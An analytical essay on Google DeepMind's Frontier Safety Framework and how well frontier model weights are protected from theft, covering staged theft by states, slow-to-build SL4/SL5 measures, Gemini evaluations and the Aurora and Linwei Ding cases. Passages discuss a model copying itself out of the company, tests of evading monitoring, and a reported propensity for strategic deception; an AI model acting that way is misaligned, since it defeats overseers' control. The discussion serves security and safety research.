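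In late 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, even perfect security for a closed model would mostly delay other people's access to its abilities. But Google has to decide how well to protect a frontier model when it has just reached a threshold, and at that point there will usually be no open-weight model that matches it. The gap may also be wider for dangerous abilities than for general ones. For example, OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss still fell short of the closed o3 in biology and cybersecurity.

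Suppose a Google model reaches the cyberattack threshold in January and an open model catches up in August. Stealing Google's weights in September would gain a thief almost nothing, but someone who steals them in February gets six months with an ability that few others have. During those six months, defenders could use the closed model to find and fix flaws before most attackers had anything comparable.

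A rebuilt data centre and its vetted staff will protect later models too, which weakens the objection Google might make that six months of protection doesn't justify the rebuilding. A leading developer replaces its best model often enough that it nearly always has something worth stealing. The argument therefore supports relaxing security for ageing models, but it is a poor guide to how well a developer should protect its newest one.

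### Security across the whole field

Google believes its recommendations "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them". This is largely right for a thief who wants a certain ability and doesn't care whose model provides it, as long as several developers' models have that ability.

The word "only" goes too far, because some threats are specific to one company, and strong security there has value against them even if no other company follows. A disgruntled Google employee with access to the company's weights can't choose to steal from whichever laboratory has the worst security. A rival's weak defences also don't help a model copy itself out of Google's systems, which Google lists among the dangers that weight security guards against. Nor do they matter to a saboteur who wants to alter the particular model that Google's customers use.

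A collective problem also doesn't clearly justify waiting for other companies to act. Google DeepMind itself called on developers to speed up work on common standards. Stein-Perlman suggested that a company that finds SL5 too costly to adopt alone could have substantially better security than its competitors, prepare to demonstrate this, say publicly that rushing has made the situation bad, and try to coordinate. Google's framework supports coordination but doesn't commit the company to the other three steps.

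### Weapons help and the chain of theft

For the weapons threshold, Google argues that the "low to medium resourced actors" who would gain most are unlikely to pose a substantial theft threat at the level of RAND's OC3 class, which includes criminal groups and insiders. This seems plausible for a handful of extremists with no hacking experience. But it relies on the unstated assumption that whoever uses the weights must also have stolen them.

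The theft could instead happen in stages:

1. An intelligence service steals the weights for its own country's AI programme. Google didn't design level 2+ to stop such an operation.
2. The service gives copies to government laboratories and contractors, so many more people can now reach the file.
3. One of those people leaks it, or a criminal group breaks into a contractor's server and publishes what it finds.
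4. A small group downloads the file, retrains the model to stop refusing, and asks it for help with a biological weapon.

The last group needs no hacking ability. Stein-Perlman pointed out in a footnote that sophisticated thieves might sell stolen weights, publish them or store them badly, and that the companies "avoid discussing this possibility". Google comes close to acknowledging it in the same entry, where it warns that a "leak" of such weights could be highly damaging because some of these weapons are hard to defend against.

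The risk that a state steals the weights and its copy then leaks to extremists can matter even if most stolen copies stay secret. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state has a 30% chance of stealing the weights in a given year and a stolen copy has a 10% chance of leaking. The chance of both is 3%. If extremists have a 1% chance of stealing the weights themselves, they are three times as likely to get them through a leak. An assessment of the risk from extremists therefore has to cover leaks from states as well as direct attacks on Google.

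Intelligence services do lose control of dangerous files. RAND lists several American agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which RAND says infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, spread using a hacking tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. The precedent is imperfect because the American and British governments blamed the attack on North Korea, another state rather than a group of amateurs, although anyone could have downloaded the tool by then.

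The best reply is that a government has good reasons to guard a model it has stolen. A secret copy of a leading model gives it an advantage over other countries, and if the model were released, someone could use it to make a biological weapon that would endanger the government's own population. These reasons make a deliberate release unlikely, but they do less to prevent a leak through an accident, a corrupt contractor or a second theft.

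Google's claim about extremists' hacking ability has also become weaker. RAND includes "well-resourced terrorist organizations" in OC3, and an OC3 operation needs at most about ten people and $1 million. Since version 3.0, the threshold has also covered actors with medium resources, some of whom might be able to hire capable hackers. Level 2+ reduces this risk but does little about a theft that begins with a state.

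### Adaptation after the theft of a hacking model

Google concedes that a model able to help greatly with cyberattacks "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors". But it argues that higher security is probably unwarranted, given its drawbacks, because of automated defence and "social adaptation as a response to exfiltration".

Google names a state as a likely thief but recommends a security level it designed for other attackers. These positions are consistent only if adaptation can prevent nearly all the harm from a theft, because a determined state would have a good chance of getting the weights.

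Defenders can't adapt in response to a theft they don't know about. A state that steals a hacking model has good reason to keep the theft secret, and RAND reported that most advanced intruders remain inside a network for years before anyone notices. Google can answer that defenders don't need to know about the theft if they have access to the same model, or one as good, because they can use it to look for flaws in their own software from the day it comes out. This answer is good for a model that Google has released, but weaker for one it is still testing, since the thief could have that model before defenders do.

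Finding flaws is also only part of defence. Someone has to write a fix, and users have to install it on every machine, because an attacker needs only one that was missed. RAND describes criminals who spread the SamSam ransomware between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified as early as 2010. The attackers who broke into the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in an employee's media software that its maker had fixed more than two years earlier. AI could speed up this work, but a hospital that can't take its machines offline will still be slow to update them.

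Google makes a similar argument about manipulation. It says the harm would develop more slowly and that social defences against large-scale misuse are viable. A slow campaign leaves more time to respond, but Google doesn't say what those defences are, and it describes research on the subject as "nascent".

Google's reasons for not recommending higher security against weapons and hacking risks are also hard to combine. For weapons, it accepts that defence is difficult and relies on the thieves being weak, while for hacking it accepts that they may be strong and relies on defence. A single model can reach both thresholds, and all its abilities are in the same weights. Neither reason covers a state that steals such a model for its hacking skills and then loses its copy, which also contains the weapons expertise.

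### Research systems and the weights inside them

Google recommends level 3 and no higher for a model that has accelerated AI research, because it expects the acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". A developer might have hundreds of copies of a model writing code, running experiments and checking one another's work, with software to coordinate them and researchers to choose the goals. Someone who stole only the weights would have to build the rest of that system themselves.

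There is some evidence that having a strong model doesn't by itself substantially speed up a laboratory's research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that some components of the research were becoming automated while humans remained involved.

But the most likely thief is a rival laboratory backed by a government, which could rebuild most easily because it already has engineers, computing power and its own software for running AI agents. It lacks the better model. Google similarly allows for outsiders building systems around the model when it tests for dangerous abilities. Google does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, but a rival could benefit from the weights without exceeding Google's effort.

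The workflow software may also be easier to steal than the model, because it is probably far smaller than a weights file and many engineers need to read and change it. If the whole system produces the acceleration, a developer has reason to protect more of it. That doesn't mean the weights need less protection, especially since they would be among the hardest parts for a thief to recreate.

Google doesn't apply this argument to a model that can fully automate AI research. It warns that a thief with such a model and enough computing power could quickly reach much more powerful capabilities, perhaps with catastrophic results, and it accepts the drawbacks of level 4 security. This exception makes sense if a model that can do a research team's entire job can also build the surrounding system. But then the argument from whole systems becomes weaker as models improve, and it could already be weak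 before they can fully automate AI research.

### Whether a developer can wait for the threshold

All six reasons concern how much security a model should have. A developer also has to decide when to start building that security. RAND wrote that some measures needed for the highest levels may take years to implement. SL4, for example, may require changes to how a company sets up its data centres.

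One measure in the SL4 benchmark, a hardware limit on outgoing traffic, shows why that level takes so long to reach. An intruder who can send out 100 megabytes a second can steal a one-terabyte weights file in less than three hours. If hardware limits the traffic to 10 kilobytes a second, the theft takes more than three years, and the company has a good chance of noticing. But a popular model's answers are also outgoing traffic, so the company must restrict the thief without slowing the service for customers. Researchers were still working on this problem in November 2025. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) presents a scheme for moving from SL3 towards SL4 by lengthening a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

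SL5 involves even more construction. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cites American government standards for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, for radio-shielded enclosures and for testing whether equipment gives off revealing signals. A company can't add such rooms and enclosures to a working data centre in a few weeks.

Google's early warning system isn't designed for delays of this length. Google sets its alert thresholds only "marginally earlier" than the actual thresholds, to catch a model that might cross them before the next round of tests. Suppose the alert comes six months ahead and level 4 takes three years to build. For two and a half years, Google would have to stop developing the model, continue with weaker protection, or use its discretion to call the existing protection adequate. The second and third options would be tempting, particularly if competitors were close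 behind.

The order of the thresholds makes this worse. Google recommends level 3 security once a model has substantially accelerated AI research, and level 4 once a model can automate it. If getting from the first threshold to the second would normally take four years, and the first model doubles the pace of research, the company has two years. It would need to start work on level 4 well before reaching the threshold for level 3.

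Google DeepMind (2025) wrote when announcing version 3.0 of the framework that it continues to apply security measures before models reach specific thresholds, as part of normal development. A company with strong ordinary security also starts from a better position than a start-up. But Google doesn't say how extensive those early measures are, and the framework sets no date or earlier trigger for starting the slow parts of level 4.

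RAND advised developers to find the measures that can't be finished quickly and start on them while still completing the lower levels. That seems right, because a developer can't wait for the threshold before starting on level 4 or 5 and has to act on a forecast that may be wrong. If the forecast is too early, the company spends money on buildings and equipment it will probably need later anyway, whereas if it is too late, the weights may be stolen before the protections are ready.

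### The 2024 exchange between Stein-Perlman and Shah

Some of these disagreements date from the framework's first days. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, criticised version 1.0 on 18 May 2024, the day after it was published. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher whom the company later listed as a developer of version 2.0, replied in the comments on the copy of the post on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk.

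Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that the document contained no commitments. It often used the word "aim" but never "commit", and it didn't match its security levels to its capability thresholds. Shah answered that DeepMind preferred to try the framework for a while and fix any problems first, because the science was at an early stage. Later versions addressed several of the criticisms.

| Criticism in May 2024 | Shah's reply | Position in version 3.1 |
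|---|---|---|
| No security level for each threshold | None on this point | Met, since version 2.0 |
| Little on security beyond developers' access to weights | Google already took many of the other measures | Mostly met, with examples such as vetting and threat hunting |
| Unclear whether "deployment" includes use inside the company | It meant external release, which is how most AI researchers use the term | Mostly met, with definitions of both and reviews of high-risk internal use |
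| No testing after release | The wording was poor, and the regular tests were meant to continue | Mostly met, through monitoring and new tests after major changes |
| Some staff could reach the weights alone at every level but the top | Companies that use a cloud provider have to trust it too | Partly met, but only from level 3 upwards |
| No commitments | DeepMind wanted to try the framework first | Partly met, with conditions for accepting risk but security levels that remain recommendations |

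On the last point, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found in 2026 that the framework still relied on internal judgement and had limited accountability to outsiders.

Shah wrote that Google already took some security measures that the framework had left out and that RAND's interim report listed at level 3. He gave two examples, an insider threat programme and advanced red-teaming. He added that the list wasn't exhaustive and that he didn't personally know the details.

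Both examples reappeared two years later among the additions that define level 2+. Google also describes background checks, another of the six additions, as a baseline control. So Google seems to have had at least three of the six in some form before it recommended them to the field, and those three can't have been too great a burden on its own research.

The reply doesn't show that Google had reached level 3 in 2024. RAND's benchmark for that level also includes restrictive interfaces and approval by more than one person for sensitive access to the weights. Stein-Perlman had asked for something close to this, which Google still doesn't recommend for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

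## What Google discloses about the protection of its own models

When Rohin Shah wrote in 2024 that Google already had an insider threat programme, that was a claim about the company's own practice. The security levels in the Frontier Safety Framework are recommendations to all frontier developers, and Google can recommend a level without having reached it. Anyone who wants to know how well Google protects Gemini's weights therefore has to distinguish between:

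- a recommended level, which Google thinks developers should apply to models with a certain capability
- a claimed level, which Google says it has in place for its own weights
- a checked level, which someone outside Google has tested and can report on.

The recommended security levels are weak evidence of how well Google protects its own models. Google says its security may often exceed the recommended minimum, so its weights may be better protected than a low recommendation suggests. The recommendation of level 4 for models that automate AI research also doesn't show that Google could provide that level today.

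### Google's claims from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 Google promised the White House that it would invest in protecting its unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders. It later reported that it was developing internal standards and technical controls to guarantee the "provenance, confidentiality, and integrity" of its models, of which confidentiality concerns theft. Google was still building these controls, so the statement was a plan rather than a claim about existing protection. Google also listed as progress the launch of a general framework for developing and using AI securely, apparently SAIF.

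Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies beforehand, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Google DeepMind was one of six companies that did so, according to the government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Google DeepMind)*, a database entry with a machine-written summary, dates DeepMind's response to 27 October and mentions a Responsible AI Council, evaluations, red-teaming and information sharing.

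The companies wrote these policies themselves, so the policies' statements about security are at most claims. Some could only describe how a company intends to protect systems it hasn't built yet. A comment in the British announcement acknowledged how hard it is to discuss the safety of systems that are "too advanced for us to have yet built".

In February 2025, when Google DeepMind first matched security levels to capability thresholds, it said it had implemented the framework in its processes for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. This claim was about how it tests and governs models. A company can run all the tests in its framework and still have security measures left to implement.

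Two months later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) set out DeepMind's technical approach to the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Flynn, DeepMind's head of security, co-wrote it. In a post about the paper, Google DeepMind (2025) said it was "exploring" ways to prevent misuse. These included security mechanisms that "could prevent malicious actors from obtaining raw access to model weights" and so from getting around its safeguards. They also included research to identify the capabilities at which a model needs stronger security. The post shows that DeepMind took weight theft seriously, but DeepMind didn't claim in it to be using these mechanisms already.

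Google made a firmer claim in version 3.1 of the framework in April 2026, writing that it uses SAIF and its common security infrastructure to "implement state-of-the-art security mitigations". The statement is in the present tense and applies to Google's own models, so Google is claiming that protection is already in place, but it doesn't specify a level.

"State-of-the-art" means that Google's measures match the best available, whereas RAND's levels are defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5, the level meant to stop top-priority state operations, was not yet achievable, so even a company with the best available security might have lost its weights to such an operation.

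The reference to SAIF doesn't establish the level either, because SAIF has no levels and no test of compliance. In the framework, Google calls it a "defense-in-depth approach", which means that an intruder who gets past one layer of protection still faces others. But two companies could apply all six elements and end up with very different protection, depending on how many people could read the weights and whether any of them could do so alone.

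The common infrastructure is easier to examine because Google links to a public description of its design. DeepMind benefits from company-wide defences that a separate laboratory might struggle to afford. But this infrastructure has to serve many engineers doing different jobs, while RAND's higher security levels depend on keeping nearly everyone away from a few files. Even a detailed description of the general design might not show who can copy Gemini's weights.

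### Checks inside Google

In its responsibility report, Google (2026) presents SAIF and the Frontier Safety Framework together as ways of managing newer risks. It says it stress-tests its systems against its policies and frameworks, including by red-teaming its models and products. In the framework, Google adds that it continually improves its security infrastructure using the results of penetration tests, in which friendly hackers try to break in. Google doesn't say whether the testers are employees or outside contractors, though this matters less to the public than whether anyone outside the company learns what they found.

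Google also promises to review the framework at least once a year, including how well the company has followed it. The results go to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Such a review is valuable because Google could find that a model's weights had less protection than it intended, but the company is still assessing itself.

The framework requires more evidence about safeguards on a model's use than about the security of its weights. If a model reaches a CCL, Google has to support its assessment of those safeguards with a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The evidence might include how often the model refuses dangerous requests and how well it resists jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its refusals. For the weights of a closed model, Google has to conclude that it has reached the recommended security level or that its security is adequate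 for some other reason. The framework doesn't require a safety case for this.

This seems backwards. A safety case based on refusals, monitoring and account bans holds only as long as the weights stay with Google, because a thief can remove the refusals and run the model without monitoring or account bans. A convincing case for releasing a dangerous model therefore needs to include an argument that nobody will steal the weights.

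### Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

For information about a particular model, Google DeepMind directs readers to its model cards and its longer safety reports, which it says contain full evaluation results and mitigation plans. The table shows how its assessments of weapons and cyber risks changed over about 14 months. "Alert" means the alert threshold.

| Model | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Security level recommended at these CCLs |
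|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Alert reached; CCL not ruled out at first, but ruled out later | Alert reached; CCL not reached | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Alert not reached | Alert reached; CCL not reached | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Biological CCL not ruled out | CCL not ruled out | 2+ |

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the cyber results for the middle model. Google gave the model 12 hard hacking challenges, each of which tested a single skill, such as writing an attack for a known flaw. The model made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and Google counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google then tried 13 harder challenges that simulated whole attacks, from scouting a network to moving through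 it. The model completed none of them, so Google concluded that it was past the alert threshold but below the CCL.

The weapons result is harder to interpret because Google had changed the test. Deep Think had reached the alert threshold under the old method, but the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the new one, which puts more weight on the additional harm a model would be likely to cause in the real world. Google said the new method was better calibrated, and it may well be. But the security Google recommends for model weights depends on these assessments, so changing the method can also change the recommendation.

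Google approved Gemini 3 Pro for release because the model had reached none of the CCLs, so the approval doesn't show whether its weights had level 2 protection. Google said it would keep applying mitigations against cyber misuse as a precaution and judged that they substantially reduced the risk. In the framework, "mitigations" can mean either weight security or safeguards on use, so that statement alone isn't a claim about the weights.

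In October 2026, Google said it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached its biological and cyber thresholds. The framework recommends Security Level 2+ for both, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's approach to the model's safety and security on 13 October, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Argon updated the same day.

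It's unclear whether the recommendation applies when Google can't tell if a model has reached a threshold, because version 3.1 attaches the security condition to a model whose assessment "indicates" that it has. But Google explained in the Gemini 3 Pro report that when it can't rule out a CCL, it labels the model accordingly and applies mitigations to match. The sensible reading is that the recommendation applies in these cases too. If Google later concludes that the model was below the threshold, as it did with Deep Think, it will have spent more on security than it needed to, but if it waits for certainty, someone might steal the weights in the meantime.

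Even on that reading, the release of Argon doesn't show that 2+ was in place, because Google could have used its discretion to judge a lower level adequate. Google would be making a claim about the level if it said that it protects Argon's weights at 2+, but not if it said only that their security is adequate, since that could equally describe a model at level 2.

Readers could not tell from a claim of 2+ exactly which measures Google had in place. Google writes that the extra measures "may include, for example" background checks, insider risk teams and the other items on its list, so two developers could both claim 2+ with different combinations of measures. Google would also need to say whether the claim covered every copy of the model, including checkpoints saved during training, since a thief would look for the least protected copy.

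There are reasons to think that Google had at least much of 2+ in place by October 2026. It seems to have had three of the six additions in some form before it recommended them. It also had plenty of warning about Argon's hacking ability, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the cyber alert threshold in 2025. It had less warning about biology, at least from the published results, because Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold only 11 months before Google said that Argon might have reached the CCL. A company can strengthen its vetting and monitoring in 11 months, but that would be a very short time for the data centre changes that level 4 may require.

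### What outside testers and raters have examined

Google's reports do include work by outsiders. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google used specialist groups that chose their own methods, and then compared their findings with its own. They examined what the model could do and how it behaved:

- On chemical and biological weapons, they found that it might save time for trained users but gave little help to less trained ones, and sometimes made things worse for them.
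- On radiological and nuclear weapons, they rated its potential for misuse as moderate, the second-lowest of four grades.
- On hacking, they found it faster than people at some well-defined tasks but weaker on hard ones.
- On extremism and threats to democracy, they sent it about 75,000 prompts and found few overtly harmful answers.
- On sabotage of AI research, they found it more capable than earlier Gemini models but unreliable at complex tasks.

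These are real external tests, and Google published at least one unflattering result from them, a finding that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. But none of the tests involved trying to steal the weights, so a model could pass them all even if any engineer could copy its weights from the server.

Some of the tests are relevant to one kind of theft, in which a model copies itself out of the company. To do that unnoticed, it would need to understand its surroundings and avoid monitoring. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved three of 11 challenges on understanding its surroundings and one of four on avoiding monitoring. Google concluded that the model was too weak at both for its deceptive behaviour to be likely to cause severe harm. This is some reassurance about self-exfiltration by Gemini 3 Pro, but it is not evidence of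 how well Google protects the weights from human thieves.

Gemini 4 Argon's report also has sections on independent testing, which Google DeepMind includes in its assessments of weapons, cyber and manipulation risks.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes what the published policies of 12 companies, including Google DeepMind, have in common. METR notes that such policies cover information security as well as model testing, safeguards and accountability. Stelling and colleagues graded such policies. A low score in their study means that the written policy is vague or incomplete, and a company with excellent security could still receive one.

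The *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models grades Google on what it makes public. Google received no points on how it pays for licensed data or where it gets new data written by people. Google said it withholds the sources of the new data "for safety and security reasons".

These comparisons help readers judge what Google has promised and how openly it communicates. They can't establish that a model has level 2+ protection, because that would take someone with access to the systems where the weights are stored and permission to examine the access rules, interview staff and try to steal the weights.

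Google could reasonably refuse to publish the details of such an examination, since a list of its controls would help an attacker plan. Admitting to weak security might also attract thieves. But these are better reasons for keeping the details secret than the security level. An inspector could confirm that Argon's weights met the goal of 2+ on a certain date, and give Google a confidential list of the weaknesses.

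### State thieves and the case for an outside inspector

Google's statements about its own models cover state attackers, though often as users of AI. To estimate how much Gemini 3 Pro might help hackers by making attacks cheaper, Google studied at least ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including espionage by states, and asked experts what each stage had cost the attackers.

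Google came closer to the subject of theft when it discussed models that can do AI research. It listed the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to malicious actors among the risks and said that most of its scenarios involve "well-resourced threat actors". That description would fit a government that steals a model to speed up its own AI programme, but also one that uses a model it obtained legally.

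Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports an interview in which Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, warned that dangerous capabilities could spread without any theft. He said that within 18 months open models could have the hacking abilities then causing concern, along with far more serious biological and nuclear ones. If that forecast, made in July 2026, is right, guarding a closed model would keep those abilities from most attackers only until about the start of 2028. But Hassabis also stressed the risks from the leading laboratories' more powerful future models. A thief will have much more to gain from the weights of those models, because nobody will be able to download an equivalent when they first appear.

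Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI was probably "only a few short years away". An AGI could presumably do the work of a team of AI researchers, the ability for which Google recommends level 4. RAND warned that some of the measures for the highest levels may take years to put in place. If Hassabis is right about the timing, Google ought to be working on them already, and the public would learn more from a report on its progress than from another recommendation.

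Hassabis proposed a regulatory body funded by the industry, staffed by technical experts and answerable to the US government. If its remit covered weight security, it could inspect laboratories and confirm the security levels they claim. It could probably do this better than most outside researchers, because a government can give inspectors access to classified intelligence about state hackers. Industry funding could make the inspectors reluctant to fail a company, so it would matter a great deal whether the government or the companies chose them.

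## Two thefts at Google: Operation Aurora and Linwei Ding

Two past thefts, one by outsiders and one by an employee, are public in some detail and provide evidence about Google's security that doesn't come from its own policies. In late 2009, attackers in China who may have been working for a state broke into Google's corporate systems and took intellectual property, in a campaign that security researchers named Operation Aurora. In 2022 and 2023, Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than 1,000 confidential files. American prosecutors have not yet convinced the trial judge that he meant to benefit a state.

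### Operation Aurora

The first public account was Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), a post by David Drummond, then the company's chief legal officer. Drummond wrote that in mid-December 2009 Google had detected a "highly sophisticated and targeted attack" originating from China, and that the attackers had stolen intellectual property, which he didn't specify. Google believed that one of their main aims was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that they had failed. They seem to have got into two accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as the creation date, but not the emails themselves. Google found that the attackers had also targeted at least 20 other large companies, in industries including finance, media and chemicals.

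Drummond did not accuse the Chinese government, and Villeneuve (2010) wrote the next day in *Google's New Approach* that the government's role was unclear. Google still treated the attack as political and announced that it would stop censoring its search results in China, even if that meant closing its search engine there.

The choice of victims suggests a state attacker, because activists' emails are valuable to a government and hard for a criminal to sell. The theft of intellectual property is weaker evidence, since a commercial spy would want that too. A state attacker is therefore the most plausible explanation, but Google's January 2010 disclosures didn't establish it. Companies often have to choose their defences without knowing who is attacking them.

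### The redesign of internal access

Drummond wrote that Google had already used what it learned to make "infrastructure and architectural improvements". Over the following years, the company rebuilt how its employees access internal systems and called the result BeyondCorp.

Companies used to treat their internal network as safe. If an attacker infected a marketing employee's laptop, a server holding source code might well answer the laptop's requests because they came from inside the network. BeyondCorp checks each request separately. It identifies the user and the device, checks that the device is in good order, and decides whether that user should have access to the service. The infected laptop can still open the marketing tools, but an attacker who wants the source code has to take over the account and device of someone who works on it.

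This approach helps protect weights because it leaves a thief with a few suitable targets instead of a whole workforce. SAIF also draws on it. Google cited BeyondCorp as a precedent when it launched the framework, and in the first element it advises organisations to use protections and expertise "built over the last two decades", a period that includes Aurora. Google developed BeyondCorp after that attack, which was probably carried out by a state. But the launch post mentioned neither state attackers nor insiders, so readers had no reason to connect BeyondCorp with either.

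BeyondCorp controls who can open a file but does much less to limit what that person does with it afterwards. An engineer with a genuine account, an approved laptop and a job that requires the file will pass every check.

### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the AI models they supported. Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal Google Cloud account.

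The indictment sorts the trade secrets in these files into seven categories:

- specifications for the main components of Google's TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself
- designs for the chips and for the machines and systems that contain them
- software that manages TPUs and spreads work among them
- designs for machines and systems built around GPUs, the AI chips Google buys from another company
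- software that manages those GPUs
- the design of a chip component in Google's SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines
- networking software for that card.

None of these categories consists of model weights. The documents explain how to build and run an AI data centre, not how to get a finished model.

Ding's method also wouldn't have worked for a large weights file. He copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which is practical for design documents but not for terabytes of numbers.

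The documents could still help someone steal weights later. They describe the software that organises thousands of chips into a single supercomputer, and an intruder who understood it might know better where models run and which systems to attack. Prosecutors didn't allege that anyone used the files this way.

### How Google missed the copying and then found it

Google already had many standard protections. It required two-factor authentication, checked every device before admitting it to the corporate network, and limited the most sensitive files to employees whose work involved them. It logged transfers to services such as Google Drive. Automated tools and human analysts looked for suspicious patterns, such as an account connecting from one place while its owner's badge opened a door in another. This description comes from prosecutors, who had to show that Google took reasonable steps to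 protect its secrets, so it probably presents the company's security favourably.

These checks are good at catching an outsider who has stolen a password, but Ding was using his own account on a Google-issued laptop. Prosecutors said that moving the material through Apple Notes helped him avoid immediate detection, presumably because the monitoring software didn't identify the new PDFs as copies of confidential files.

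In June 2022, a few weeks after the first upload, the head of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent nearly five months in China that winter and took part in meetings with Rongshu's investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan, to develop software for managing AI data centres. A company document said of Google's platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about his involvement with either company.

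On 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded more files from China to a second personal account. Google noticed within six days. Ding told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. He didn't mention the earlier uploads, which were still in the first account. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he also downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement.

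Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing the month before. It suspended his access, locked his laptop and searched his network history, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security footage showed that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days in December while he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

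Google had therefore held evidence of the first upload for 19 months. It had recorded what Ding did but didn't recognise the pattern. After it caught him making new uploads, it took three weeks to find the earlier ones. With a weights file, a delay that long could matter a great deal, because the thief could have made any number of copies by then.

### The charges and the Chinese state

Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of trade secret. For espionage, they also had to prove that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or an organisation or agent connected to one.

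Their evidence was mostly about what Ding hoped to do with the technology. He had cited Chinese government policies on AI in a presentation for potential investors. He had applied to a state-sponsored "talent" programme in Shanghai, promising to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international standards. An internal Zhisuan memo discussed selling services to government agencies and universities. The US Department of Justice also said the trial evidence showed that he intended to help two state-controlled entities work on an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

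A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence but upheld the seven for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports, and found that the evidence didn't prove deliberate collusion with the Chinese government.

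Ding received a 12-month prison sentence, although each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports the sentence and the Justice Department's appeal against the loss of the espionage charges. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Early official statements that he stole "on behalf of China's government" are therefore out of date unless the department wins its appeal.

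In October 2026 the American government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on MiraclePlus (a start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan) and on three firms linked to MiraclePlus. The State Department said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from a significant theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry objected and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

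Ding was an insider, but the evidence so far doesn't show that he was a state attacker, and a successful appeal wouldn't necessarily change that. Chhabria had earlier ruled, according to Courthouse News, that the espionage law doesn't require a government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. A person can therefore commit economic espionage by acting alone in the hope of helping a government, without working for it as a state attacker would.

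The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* also notes that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government. This distinction matters in court, but it's less useful for deciding how to protect a model. If an engineer steals weights to start a company, an intelligence service could buy them from that company, hack it or demand a copy. The government would then get the model without attacking the developer, and the only defences in its way would be those designed to stop an ordinary dishonest employee.

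### The missing controls

The table compares the main weaknesses in the two cases with SAIF and with the measures Google DeepMind added at Security Level 2+. Google's 2010 post didn't describe how the Aurora attackers got in, so the Aurora entry is the weakness that BeyondCorp addresses.

| Weakness | SAIF | Security Level 2+ |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora: too much trust in machines inside the network | Covered by the first element, with BeyondCorp as a precedent | Covered by access management, which is already part of level 2 |
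| Ding: no barrier to uploading files to a personal account | Covered only in general terms | Not among the additions; level 3 adds barriers to moving data out |
| Ding: nobody recognised the pattern in the logs | Covered by the second element, though Google's examples concern a model's inputs and outputs | Covered by insider risk teams and constant monitoring |
| Ding: undisclosed work for other companies | Not in the six elements; the later Risk Map warns about insiders | Partly covered by insider risk teams and background checks |

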